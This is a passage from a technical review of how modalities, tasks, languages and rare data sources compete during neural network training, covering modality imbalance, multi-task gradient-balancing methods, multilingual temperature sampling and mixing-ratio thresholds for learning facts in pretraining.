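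The proof requires single-layer encoders, a fixed final layer and a very large number of classes. The assumption that q is at least 3 is especially important because it turns a slight lead into an overwhelming one. The paper also overstates one conclusion. The theorem guarantees only that the losing encoder has an error of at least 1/K, the equivalent of getting one class in K wrong, yet the paper describes this as almost random guessing.

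In an experiment on classifying products from images and text, joint training reduced the image encoder's accuracy to zero on a few classes, including "fabric", that an image-only network could partly recognise. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion through a separate proof that doesn't model the training process. The proof shows that joint training learns fewer features from each modality than separate training does.

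### How long the second modality has to wait

Linear networks, which have no activation functions, are simple enough that one can calculate when they learn each modality. Suppose each modality has its own two-layer path, all weights start very small, and the network trains on squared error. Each path's contribution then grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the covariance between its input and the remaining error. If two paths grow at the same rate and one starts 10% larger, it stays 10% larger. The data therefore determine which modality the network learns first, and the random starting weights hardly matter, unlike in the proof by Huang and colleagues.

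Let A be the modality with the larger covariance at the start. The network learns A after a time t_A and B after a time t_B, where

t_B / t_A = 1 + (c_A − c_B) / c_B′.

Here c_B′ is B's covariance with the error that remains after the network has learned A. If c_A is 1, c_B is 0.5 and the two inputs are unrelated, c_B′ is still 0.5 and the network takes twice as long to learn B as A. If the inputs overlap so much that learning A reduces c_B′ to 0.1, B takes six times as long as A.

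The wait also grows with the number of layers before the two inputs meet, for the same reason that depth widens the gap in gradient starvation. When the inputs meet in the first layer, there is little or no wait.

The network may learn the less useful modality first, because covariance depends on the size of the input as well as its relevance. Suppose the correct output is one sixth of A plus all of B, where A and B are independent and have standard deviations of 3 and 1. Their covariances with the output are 1.5 for A and 1 for B, so the network learns A first, although A accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the output. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives a toy example of the same effect, known as "superficial modality preference".

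With plenty of data, the network eventually learns B unless c_B′ is zero. But it may never learn B if it has more weights than it needs to fit its training examples. During a long delay, such a network can use A to fit everything that remains, including the noise, leaving no error from which to learn B. This connects the overfitting that Wang and colleagues measured with the lasting dominance of one modality in Huang and colleagues' proof. It also fits the CIFAR-100 experiment, where the network could memorise 2,500 photographs long before it had learned from the other 47,500.

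Results for linear networks extend to ordinary ones only in certain settings. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) argues more broadly that findings from wide, shallow networks don't transfer to the deep ones used in practice. Its experiments used pairs of similar images, such as the two views of a stereo camera, so neither source was more informative or easier to learn. Even then, early training had lasting effects on how well deep networks combined the sources.

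### Measuring which modality lost

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured how much a trained network depends on each modality. They used networks with one branch per modality and connections between the branches. To find out how much a branch gains from the other modality, they replaced the information coming through the connections with its average over the training data. The conditional utilisation rate is the relative loss of accuracy:

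u = (accuracy with the connection − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the connection.

In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth, while the depth branch lost only 1% without colour. Wu and colleagues propose that joint training is greedy, meaning the network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns fastest and then stops learning to use the others. The 1% loss doesn't prove this by itself, since it would also be small if the depth images already contained everything useful in the colour video.

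Li, Li and colleagues (2023) made the comparison needed to detect crowding out in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*. They trained networks on one modality alone and checked how much of what those networks learned was also present in the joint network. On CREMA-D, a dataset of actors speaking with one of six emotions, vision alone gave an accuracy of 75.9% and sound alone 62.6%, but the joint network scored only 61.1%. When they isolated each modality's contribution inside the joint network, sound scored 57.1%, while vision, the more informative modality, scored 22.7%, not far above the 16.7% expected from guessing.

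The joint network might still have learned useful visual features without relying on them. To check, Li and colleagues trained a linear model to reproduce the outputs of the vision-only network from the joint network's last hidden layer. The linear model missed 76% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 46% for sound. So the joint network either lacked most of what the vision-only network had learned or held it in a form that a linear model could not recover. On AV-MNIST, another dataset of images and sound, vision was again more informative than sound, but this time it lost less. Across their datasets, Li and colleagues found no consistent relation between how informative a modality was and how much it lost.

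The CREMA-D figures need some caution because Burenko and Vetrov report that several published results on it are too high due to data leakage, where information from the test examples reached training. On a clean split, a joint network scored 56.7%, a pair of video networks 62.8% and a pair of sound networks 58.2%. The joint network still came last, but video's advantage over sound was much smaller. The comparison also slightly favours the pairs, since averaging two networks tends to raise accuracy.

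Joint training also hurt the more informative modality most on another dataset. In *Detached and Interactive Multimodal Learning*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on UCF101, a set of videos of human actions. Optical flow alone scored 55.1% and still images alone scored 43.0%. When one network was trained on both, flow fell to 33.8% and images to 37.5%. The whole network scored 51.9%, below flow alone.

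### Slowing down the leader

One way to reduce the competition is to adjust the gradients during training. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022) introduced OGM, which estimates at each step how well each modality predicts the right answer and shrinks the gradient of the better one. The follow-up, *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024), explains that OGM shrinks this gradient more when the gap between the modalities is larger and leaves the weaker modality's gradient unchanged. The weaker modality benefits indirectly, because the error they share shrinks more slowly, leaving it more time to learn.

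Wu and colleagues instead track how fast the network learns from each modality and steer training toward the one it has been learning from more slowly. They measure this speed by the size of the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Their method improved accuracy on three datasets, including the hand gesture dataset.

OGM pushes the modalities toward equal performance, which isn't always sensible when one really is more informative. The adaptive gradient modulation (AGM) of Li and colleagues allows for lasting differences. It multiplies a modality's gradient by

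κ = exp(−α(r − τ)),

where r is the modality's current lead over the others, τ is based on a running average of that lead, and α sets the strength of the correction. A modality slows down only when its lead exceeds its usual size. If α is 1, r is 1.5 and τ is 1.2, its gradient shrinks to 74% of its normal size. To estimate r, AGM compares the network's output with and without each input, so it also works when the modalities mix before the final layer.

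Li and colleagues compared the methods on CREMA-D:

| Training | Whole network | Sound within it | Vision within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 61.1% | 57.1% | 22.7% |
| Gradient-Blending | 62.0% | 19.6% | 16.9% |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 63.1% | 43.1% | 16.9% |
| OGM with an added generalisation step | 68.2% | 55.2% | 36.3% |
| AGM | 78.5% | 48.6% | 57.9% |

AGM moved the network toward its more informative modality, but sound lost accuracy and vision remained 18 points below what it achieved alone. On AV-MNIST and a humour dataset, AGM raised accuracy by only 1 to 2.5 points. OGM's benefit is also in doubt. On the clean CREMA-D split, Burenko and Vetrov measured 56.7% both with and without OGM, while the best method they tested for balancing joint training reached 65.0%.

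Two papers suggest why changing the gradients may not be enough. *RollingQ* (2025) tracked the encoders' gradients in a transformer that combined sound and vision through attention. In the middle of training, attention shifted to the favoured modality, which gave it more influence on the answer. Its encoder's gradient also grew, and stayed larger than the other encoder's for the rest of the run. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes the collapse partly to the layers that combine the modalities, where single neurons mix features from several of them. Training a failing modality's encoder to imitate the surviving ones helped separate these features and prevent the collapse.

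### Giving each modality its own objective

A more direct solution is to stop the modalities from sharing an error. Suppose the combined network is 95% confident in the right answer, but the weaker modality alone would be only 30% confident. Both encoders then train on an error of 0.05, although the weaker one would have an error of 0.70 with its own loss. Fan and colleagues therefore argue that the shared objective causes the problem and that methods like OGM only reduce its effects.

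The first method trained a separate network for each modality and averaged their predictions. This raised accuracy from 70.8% with joint training to 82.7% on CREMA-D, and from 51.9% to 64.4% on UCF101. On AVE, a dataset of events that are both visible and audible, averaging made no real difference (69.4%, against 69.7% for joint training).

Their full method, DI-MML, keeps the separate losses but lets the encoders learn from each other in a limited way. An additional classifier shared by both modalities encourages the encoders to represent classes similarly. Another loss trains the less useful parts of one encoder's output to match useful parts of the other's, without changing the useful parts. The researchers then freeze the encoders and train a module to combine their outputs. DI-MML scored 83.7% on CREMA-D, 65.8% on UCF101 and 75.4% on AVE. On the first two datasets it was only about one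 point better than simple averaging, so most of the improvement there came from removing the shared objective.

On the clean CREMA-D split, Burenko and Vetrov found that one sound network and one video network, trained separately and averaged, scored 71.1%, more than any joint method they tested. Separate training works less well when the answer depends on a combination of inputs. In Hateful Memes, for example, a harmless caption can become hateful next to a particular picture. Pictures alone gave 51.4% and text alone gave 71.3%. A joint network scored 72.4%, which was better than combining the separate networks, but the gain is so small that it isn't clear the joint network learned to combine pictures and text either.

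This remedy suits modalities because each has its own encoder. In a language model, safety examples and coding examples already have separate errors, and giving them separate losses would not stop their gradients from competing over shared weights.

### Text, images and sound in large models

Networks that answer questions about pictures often rely too heavily on text. Wu and colleagues cite several earlier studies which found that such networks ignored the image and relied on correlations between the wording of questions and answers. For example, a network can answer that a banana is yellow without using the image. If the wording predicts most of the training answers, starvation is a plausible explanation for why the network neglects the image.

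Most evidence on current large models is about their behaviour after training. *Tri-PvP* (2026) tests models that accept text, images and sound on cases where the modalities conflict. Linear classifiers trained on the activations in each layer of two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen2.5, could generally detect a bias toward one modality from the early layers onward. In Qwen2.5 the classifiers were almost as accurate after the first few layers as at the end, whereas in Gemma 4 their accuracy peaked in the middle to late layers. Bias toward images was the easiest to detect and bias toward sound the hardest.

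These results show that the bias isn't only a matter of how the model chooses its final answer. They don't show that models generally favour text, since a bias that is easy to detect isn't necessarily common. They also don't show that training on text kept the models from learning about images or sound, because a model might interpret an image correctly and still follow the text when the two disagree. *RollingQ* follows the competition during training, but in much smaller networks that use sound and vision, where the favoured modality was sound.

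Reliance on text could also come from the order of training. *Critical Learning Periods* describes a trend of pretraining a model on one modality, such as text, and then attaching encoders already trained on images or sound. The paper argues that such a model fails to capture information available only from the combination of modalities, and that training should include all of them from the beginning. If this is right, rebalancing a later joint stage may not be enough, because text gained its advantage before that stage began. However, the paper's evidence comes from pairs of images, not from models that started with text.

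## Tasks whose gradients differ in size or point in opposite directions

In supervised multi-task learning, each task has its own labels and loss. A network for self-driving cars, for example, may train on street photographs to label each pixel as road, car or building and to estimate how far away it is. Learning to recognise cars doesn't remove the error on distances, so gradient starvation is less of a concern than with modalities that share one loss. The tasks compete because they change the same weights, which can lead to gradient domination, gradient conflict or both.

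### Domination and conflict with two weights

Suppose a network with two shared weights trains on two tasks with gradients g₁ and g₂. If an update changes the weights by −ηd, gᵢ·d measures the progress on task i, which is ‖gᵢ‖² when the task trains alone.

One task can dominate another even when their gradients don't conflict, as with g₁ = (10, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1). These gradients are at right angles, so neither task harms the other, and the second task's progress under the sum (10, 1) is 1, as it would be alone. But the learning rate must be low enough to keep the first task stable, which slows the second, and developers often cap the length of the update too. With a cap of 1, the update shrinks to (0.995, 0.0995), and the second task makes a tenth of the progress it would make alone. Rescaling both gradients to the same length before adding them raises that to 71%.

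Let g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so rescaling them to equal length changes nothing, but the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), and each task makes progress of 0.4 instead of the 1 it would make alone. When two gradients have equal length, conflict can slow or stop progress on the tasks, but it can't make either loss rise.

A task's loss can rise in joint training when its gradient is much smaller than another task's and the two conflict in direction. If the loss gradients are g₁ = (10, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), their sum is (9.4, 0.8). The dot product of g₂ with this sum is −5, so a small gradient descent step on the combined loss increases the second task's loss.

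### Four methods for rebalancing tasks

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, proposed adjusting the task weights wᵢ during training until the gradients have suitable lengths. The method trains the weights to minimise

Σ |Gᵢ − Ḡ · rᵢ^α|,

where Gᵢ is the length of task i's weighted gradient and Ḡ is the average length. The factor rᵢ is the fraction of the task's initial loss that remains, divided by the average of that fraction across tasks. If one task still has 80% of its initial loss and another has 40%, their factors are 1.33 and 0.67. With α = 1, the lagging task's target length is then twice the other's, and with α = 0 all the targets are equal.

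Uncertainty weighting uses the losses and ignores the gradients. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, write one version of its objective as

Σ (Lᵢ/σᵢ + log σᵢ),

where σᵢ is a trainable estimate of the noise in task i. The best value of σᵢ is Lᵢ itself, so each task ends up with a weight of 1/Lᵢ. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the loss by 100 and divides the weight by 100, which leaves training unchanged. But a task with a modest loss and a very long gradient can still dominate.

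The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for an update that helps every task. It chooses non-negative weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

‖Σ αᵢgᵢ‖².

For two tasks, α₁ = g₂·(g₂ − g₁)/‖g₁ − g₂‖², clipped to [0, 1]. When no update improves every task, the minimum is zero and training stops. Training also stops when a single task's gradient reaches zero, even if the losses on the other tasks could still fall a lot.

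PCGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), works on directions. Whenever gᵢ·gⱼ is negative, it removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ.

For the pair (10, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), the dot product is −6. The first gradient becomes (10, 0) + 6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (6.4, 4.8), and the second becomes (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.06 × (10, 0) = (0, 0.8). Their sum is (6.4, 5.6). With this sum as the update, each task makes 64% of the progress it would make alone.

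| Method | Weights on g₁ and g₂ | Progress on task 1 | Progress on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 and 1 | 94 | −5.0 |
| GradNorm with α = 0 | 0.18 and 1.82 | 7.3 | 0.73 |
| MGDA | 0.06 and 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| PCGrad | 1.06 and 7 | 64 | 0.64 |

PCGrad leaves the pair at right angles unchanged, where the only problem is that one gradient dominates the other. For the pair of equal length, it gives (0.64, 1.28), which is 1.6 times the plain sum, so a higher learning rate would have the same effect. With two tasks, PCGrad changes the direction of the update only when the gradients both conflict and differ in length.

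With more than two tasks, PCGrad makes its projections in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which introduced a rival method called CAGrad, notes that this random order matters in practice. It takes this as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right. It also points out that PCGrad's convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex losses (losses shaped like a single bowl).

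### Can fixed weights do as well?

Every update in the table is a weighted sum of the same two gradients. Recomputing the weights at every step is worth the extra computation only if the weights need to change during training or good fixed weights are hard to find. Two groups tested this in 2022.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared the plain sum with MGDA, PCGrad and several other methods, including one that draws random weights at every step, and tuned the regularisation separately for each. On CelebA, where the network predicts 40 attributes of each portrait, the plain sum scored 90.90%, PCGrad 90.93%, MGDA 90.22% and one form of random weighting 90.99%. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum because it computed 40 separate gradients at every step. On 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, trained with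 reinforcement learning, no method did significantly better than the plain sum. Training took 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods work partly as regularisers. Without other regularisation, the plain sum and most of the specialised methods quickly drove the CelebA training loss toward its minimum on every task. The plain sum overfitted sooner, but it performed as well as the specialised methods when training was stopped early. This limits how far the finding applies to crowding out, because tasks compete little when a network can fit all 40 of them, so a better optimiser has little conflict to resolve.

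Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, used a small model to make the competition between tasks worse. They trained it to translate English into French and one other language, and varied the share of French from 10% to 90%. For each pair of languages they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine shares and six learning rates. The best of these models form a Pareto front, meaning that no other model does better than them on one task without doing worse on the other.

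For French and Chinese, MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm and the other methods all reached this front, but none went beyond it. Their task weights mostly stayed nearly constant during training, which explains why fixed weights could match them. For French, with 41 million examples, and Romanian, with 610,000, fixed weights of about 0.7 for French and 0.3 for Romanian gave the best test results on both languages. The specialised methods settled near equal weights and did worse.

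MGDA also cut training speed from 11.5 steps a second to 4.8. Xin and colleagues found that making the model four times as deep slowed training by about the same amount and improved the whole Pareto front.

They suspect that poorly tuned baselines explain many of the gains in earlier papers. Published error rates for the weighted sum on CelebA range from 8.7% to 10.0%, a much wider spread than the differences between methods in either 2022 study. In their translation experiments, results varied six to seven times as much across only three learning rates as across random seeds.

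The two groups disagree about whether the loss weights need tuning. On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, the loss for labelling pixels is about ten times the loss for estimating distance. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough, whereas most of Xin and colleagues' best models were trained with a weight below 0.2 on the labelling task. Part of the disagreement may come from how they chose the final model. Kurin and colleagues allowed a different checkpoint for each performance measure, which can hide a trade-off that would appear in a single checkpoint.

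Elich and colleagues question whether gradient conflict is specific to multi-task learning. On three image datasets, they found no consistent evidence that gradients differ more in direction between two tasks than between two photographs used for the same task. Gradient lengths, however, consistently differed more between tasks. This favours rescaling gradients over projecting them. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) also favours rescaling, because the task weights found by grid search brought most tasks' gradients to similar lengths.

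### Trade-offs that no weighting can reach

When all the losses are convex, every point on the Pareto front minimizes a weighted sum of the losses for some choice of fixed weights. Neural network losses aren't convex, and Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that weighted sums can miss parts of the front even in a two-layer linear network.

Their proof concerns networks with fewer hidden units than tasks. A network with at least as many hidden units as tasks can fit all of them as well as any linear model could, and training finds that solution with any positive task weights. A narrower network has to compromise. Suppose it has one hidden unit and three tasks, and the ideal predictions for any two tasks have a correlation of −0.2. The most balanced solution captures 36% of what is predictable in each task, or 108% in total. With equal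 weights, the best solution captures 120% in total, which could be split as 60%, 60% and 0%, or as 80%, 20% and 20%. No other weights make the balanced solution the best one, because under every weighting some lopsided solution scores better.

For a network with one hidden unit, Hu and colleagues show that weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front if one can reverse the signs of some tasks so that no two are negatively correlated. Under some technical assumptions, weighted sums can't reach the whole front unless this condition holds. The example can't meet it, because reversing one task changes the signs of two of the three correlations, and at least one is always negative. If the tasks are random, the chance of meeting the condition falls very fast as the number of tasks grows.

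They then trained a network with one hidden unit on three tasks from SARCOS, a robotics dataset, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well and the rest did badly. MGDA found balanced solutions that none of the weightings had reached.

The proof covers only linear networks in which the number of hidden units is either one or one less than the number of tasks, and all the tasks must share the same inputs. Hu and colleagues say they aren't refuting Xin and colleagues, whose results they consider valuable but in need of a new theory. The proof shows that a weighted sum can fail when a network is too small for its tasks, but not how often this happens in practice. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) adds that the usual guarantees for weighted sums don't fully carry over to language-model alignment.

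### What Adam equalises and what it doesn't

Many multi-task networks consist of a shared body and a small separate head for each task. If a task's loss is multiplied by a constant a, the gradient in its head grows by the same factor. Adam divides the average gradient m by the square root of the average squared gradient v, so the head's update becomes

η · am / √(a²v) = η · m / √v,

and the constant cancels out. In the shared body it doesn't, and a task with a larger loss still has more influence.

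How much progress each task makes also depends on which weights it uses. Without its running averages, Adam uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. If two tasks have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), the update is (1, 1), so each task moves its own weight equally far. Rotating both gradients by 45 degrees gives (7.1, 7.1) and (−0.7, 0.7), with the same lengths and the same right angle between them. Their sum is about (6.4, 7.8), so the update is still (1, 1), but this is at right angles to the second task's gradient, and that task makes no progress.

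The choice of optimiser and learning rate can matter more than the choice of multi-task method. The CAGrad paper used a small artificial problem to show that CAGrad finds the best solution while minimising a plain sum of the task losses gets stuck. Elich and colleagues repeated the test with Adam and a learning rate 100 times higher, and the plain sum reached the best solution in 709 steps, compared with 802 for CAGrad. On Cityscapes, no specialised method trained using gradient descent with momentum beat the plain sum with Adam on every measure.

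If each task has its own copy of Adam, differences in gradient size also cancel in the shared weights. But *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) warns that multiplying a task's gradients by a constant then has no effect, so a developer who wants to favour a rare task must raise its learning rate. *MTAdam* (2020) instead matches the average gradient lengths of the different losses in every layer.

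A language model usually has no separate heads, since all its training data passes through the same output layer, so it gets little of this automatic balancing except on weights used mostly for particular tokens.

### Rare and common languages in one translation model

Multilingual translation is a useful larger test, because the tasks are alike in form but differ enormously in the amount of data. Developers usually control the balance with temperature sampling. If language i has Dᵢ examples, the chance of drawing one of them is

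pᵢ ∝ Dᵢ^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 keeps the natural proportions, and higher values give rare languages more weight. In mC4, a collection of web text, English has about 16,700 times as much text as Scottish Gaelic. At a temperature of 3.33, the model trains on only about 19 times as much English as Scottish Gaelic.

In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) tested for crowding out in models of four sizes. Their main experiment used 15.2 million English–Spanish examples and between an eighth and eight times as many examples in other languages. In models with 11 or 44 million parameters, more data in other languages made Spanish translation worse. This did not happen in a model with 176 million parameters when Spanish made up 20% of the data, and a model with 704 million did clearly better than one trained on Spanish alone.

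The largest model benefited from training on other languages even when Spanish was only about 3% of the data. With 3.8 million Spanish examples and 32 times as many in other languages, its loss on Spanish was more than 10% lower than with Spanish alone. Once the language being tested had plenty of data, neither the similarity of the languages nor their number mattered much. For translation into English, only the smallest model showed any interference.

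BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, show how size and temperature interact in their models for 15 languages. French has 40.9 million examples, German 4.5 million and Gujarati 156,000.

| Model and training | French | German | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million parameters, one language | 35.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 |
| 11 million, all languages, T = 1 | 31.9 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| 11 million, all languages, T = 5 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 9.2 |
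| 704 million parameters, one language | 40.0 | 25.8 | 1.3 |
| 704 million, all languages, T = 1 | 40.7 | 26.5 | 10.3 |
| 704 million, all languages, T = 2 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 12.4 |
| 704 million, all languages, T = 5 | 38.9 | 26.7 | 13.0 |

At a temperature of 1, Gujarati made up less than 0.1% of the examples and still gained from joint training, even in the smallest model. German made up 2.4% and lost more than any other language, so rarity alone doesn't predict which languages get crowded out. Gujarati had too little data to be learned well alone and could benefit from training on the other languages. German had enough data to be learned well alone, but not enough to keep that performance when it shared a small model with other languages. A temperature of 5, which earlier work had largely used, helped the rare languages in small models but made the large model somewhat worse at French.

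Shaham and colleagues conclude that a bigger model and a well-chosen temperature make complicated methods for reducing interference largely unnecessary. They tested at most 15 languages and did not determine how large a model would need to be for much larger sets of languages.

With a fixed temperature, the model may also overfit the rare languages long before it has finished learning the common ones. In *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) therefore trained on the common language first and then on a mixture. For French and Romanian, they trained for 400,000 steps on French alone and then 50,000 on both. The model translated into Romanian better than any model trained with a fixed mixture, and it needed less Romanian data to do so. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2022 study by Xin and colleagues,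 in which no specialised method beat the best fixed weights.

The gain came partly from French giving the model a better starting point for Romanian, and partly from the second stage being short enough to use a high share of Romanian without much overfitting. Restarting the learning rate halfway through an ordinary mixed run didn't produce the same gain, and neither did stronger dropout. Using only Romanian in the second stage made the model forget French and left it worse at Romanian too. The order made no difference for French and Chinese, which both have tens of millions of examples.

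Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 13-billion-parameter model and five languages. Training on English first gave the best results for Gujarati, Gaelic and Swahili, and also slightly improved English. Restarting the learning rate for the second stage was important, because the model learned new languages extremely slowly once the rate had decayed. A developer who adds a small dataset late in a long run could therefore mistake the effect of a low learning rate for crowding out.

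### Task balance in current large models

Methods that need a separate gradient for every task are hard to use in a large model. *GCond* (2025) describes the original versions of PCGrad, CAGrad and GradNorm as too demanding for many modern networks, and proposes a less demanding variant of PCGrad that accumulates gradients over several batches. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) points out that large training runs split the gradients across many devices, so no device holds a complete one. The paper also finds that conflicts between languages concentrate in a few layers, so it resolves them separately within each block of gradients the training software already uses. A cosine averaged over the whole model might miss conflict in a few layers, even though that conflict could matter.

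Wu and colleagues found that domination also occurs in large models, in reinforcement learning. *WePM* (2026), on models that handle both text and images, attributes a task's influence to the natural size of its gradient, the weight on its loss and how often it appears in training. Its method sets the weight and frequency explicitly and does not change the gradients' directions.

Doubling either a task's weight or its frequency doubles its average contribution to the update. Raising the frequency adds less noise than raising the weight, but a small dataset then repeats sooner, and the model may overfit it.

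## Rare data in language-model pretraining

In the translation experiments, larger models suffered much less from competition between languages, which suggests that the smaller models lacked the capacity to learn them all. Pretraining can create the same problem, because a language model learns from a huge amount of web text and from much smaller collections of denser material. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) reports that less than 0.1% of the pretraining tokens for the open model OLMo 2 came from Wikipedia. Competition for capacity can then keep the model from learning anything from a rare source.

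### A threshold in the mixing ratio

Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies of invented people, mixed into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text. Each biography gave a person's date of birth, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all chosen at random. The wording changed every time, so the model had to learn the facts rather than a fixed string. To test recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it finished the sentence correctly.

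The models had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment, models with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. The mixing ratio is the share of tokens that came from the biographies.

| Mixing ratio | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% or 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

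When biographies made up 25% of the training mixture, the model saw each one about 250 times and still recalled almost nothing. Guessing gives 0.4%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing when their share was 30% or less, but about 80% when it was 40%. Model size had a similar threshold. With the mixture fixed, models below a certain size recalled almost nothing, while somewhat larger ones recalled more than 60%.

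Another comparison is close to the test for crowding out. The researchers trained 70-million-parameter models on data that was 20%, 40% or 80% biographies, with the rest web text. Training ran for 64, 32 and 16 billion tokens respectively, so each model saw the biographies the same number of times. The models recalled 0.5%, 40% and 87% of the facts. Since only the amount of web text differed, it must have crowded out the biographies.

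Longer training didn't help much. At a ratio of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after training on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. At high ratios, halving the ratio roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given level of recall, but at low ratios the training needed grew exponentially or faster as the ratio fell. That growth is much steeper than in the toy problem with a separate parameter for each signal, where a weak signal only takes proportionally longer to learn.

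The threshold applies to skills as well as facts. Gu and colleagues found thresholds for calculating the slope of a line and for picking the largest of 30 numbers. In the second task, a small model above the threshold reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples. There are 10⁶⁰ possible lists, so the model must have learned a procedure. This matters for safety training, which mostly aims to teach behaviour rather than facts.

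### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit into a bag of limited size. The bag is the model's capacity, and an item's value is the amount by which learning it reduces the average loss over the whole mixture. They assume a fully trained model has learned the best selection that fits.

Suppose each pattern or fact takes up one unit of capacity, and a model learns the ones that most reduce its overall loss on the training mixture. The most useful pattern in web text lowers the loss on web text by 0.64, and each further pattern lowers it by half as much as the one before. The rare source contains five facts, each of which lowers the loss on that source by 0.2. If the rare source makes up 10% of the mixture and web text the rest, each fact lowers the overall loss by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The fifth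 web pattern lowers it by 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, and the sixth by 0.018. A model with five units of capacity therefore learns five web patterns and no facts, while a model with ten units also learns all five facts. If the rare source makes up only 1% of the mixture, each fact lowers the overall loss by 0.002, which is less than each of the first nine web patterns does, so the ten-unit model learns just one fact.

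The change is abrupt because all the facts have the same value and so become worth learning at the same point. To find that point in general, let M be the model's capacity in bits, and suppose that a model using m bits for web text can reach a loss of C + A·m^(−α) on it. If r is the mixing ratio, one more bit spent on web text lowers the total loss by

(1 − r) · Aα · m^(−α−1).

One more bit spent on facts lowers it by r·p, where p is the frequency of each fact within the rare source. The model learns no facts if they are worth less than web text even when web text already fills all M bits. For small r, the critical mixing ratio is therefore about

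r* ≈ Aα / (p · M^(α+1)).

The researchers estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, so a model ten times larger should be able to learn facts about 19 times rarer. To check this, they trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies that differed widely in frequency and together made up 1% of the tokens. For each size, they found the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, compared with the predicted 1.283 (1 + α), so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. Published models such as Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 showed a similar trend when the researchers used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for a fact's frequency in the training data.

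A model below the threshold can still have more than enough capacity to store the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that well-trained models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports about 2.2. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters can store 140 million bits, and the facts about 320,000 people take only about 15 million. The biographies would fit, but using the same capacity for web text lowers the total loss more.

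The experiments don't match the theory exactly. If the biographies need about a tenth of the model's capacity and recall starts to rise at a ratio of 25%, the theory predicts complete recall by about 28%. In the experiment, recall was only 58% at a ratio of 45%. Incomplete training may explain the difference, since the theory describes only a fully trained model.

The theory also assumes that the two sources share no information, which is reasonable for invented biographies but not for related subjects. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model trained on a mixture of mathematical web text and worked reasoning. A 10% share of reasoning data lowered the loss to 1.613, close to the minimum of 1.608 at 20%. Much of what a model learns from mathematical web text also helps it follow worked solutions, so it can learn from the smaller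 source without learning much less from the larger one.

### Learning more by using less of the data

A developer may be unable to raise the mixing ratio without harming the model's other abilities. The formula offers another option, which is to raise p, the frequency of each fact within the rare source. Gu and colleagues did this by simply throwing away some of the biographies. They kept the mixing ratio at 20%, so the remaining biographies appeared more often. These are the results for the model with 410 million parameters:

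| Biographies kept | Facts recalled about the people kept |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

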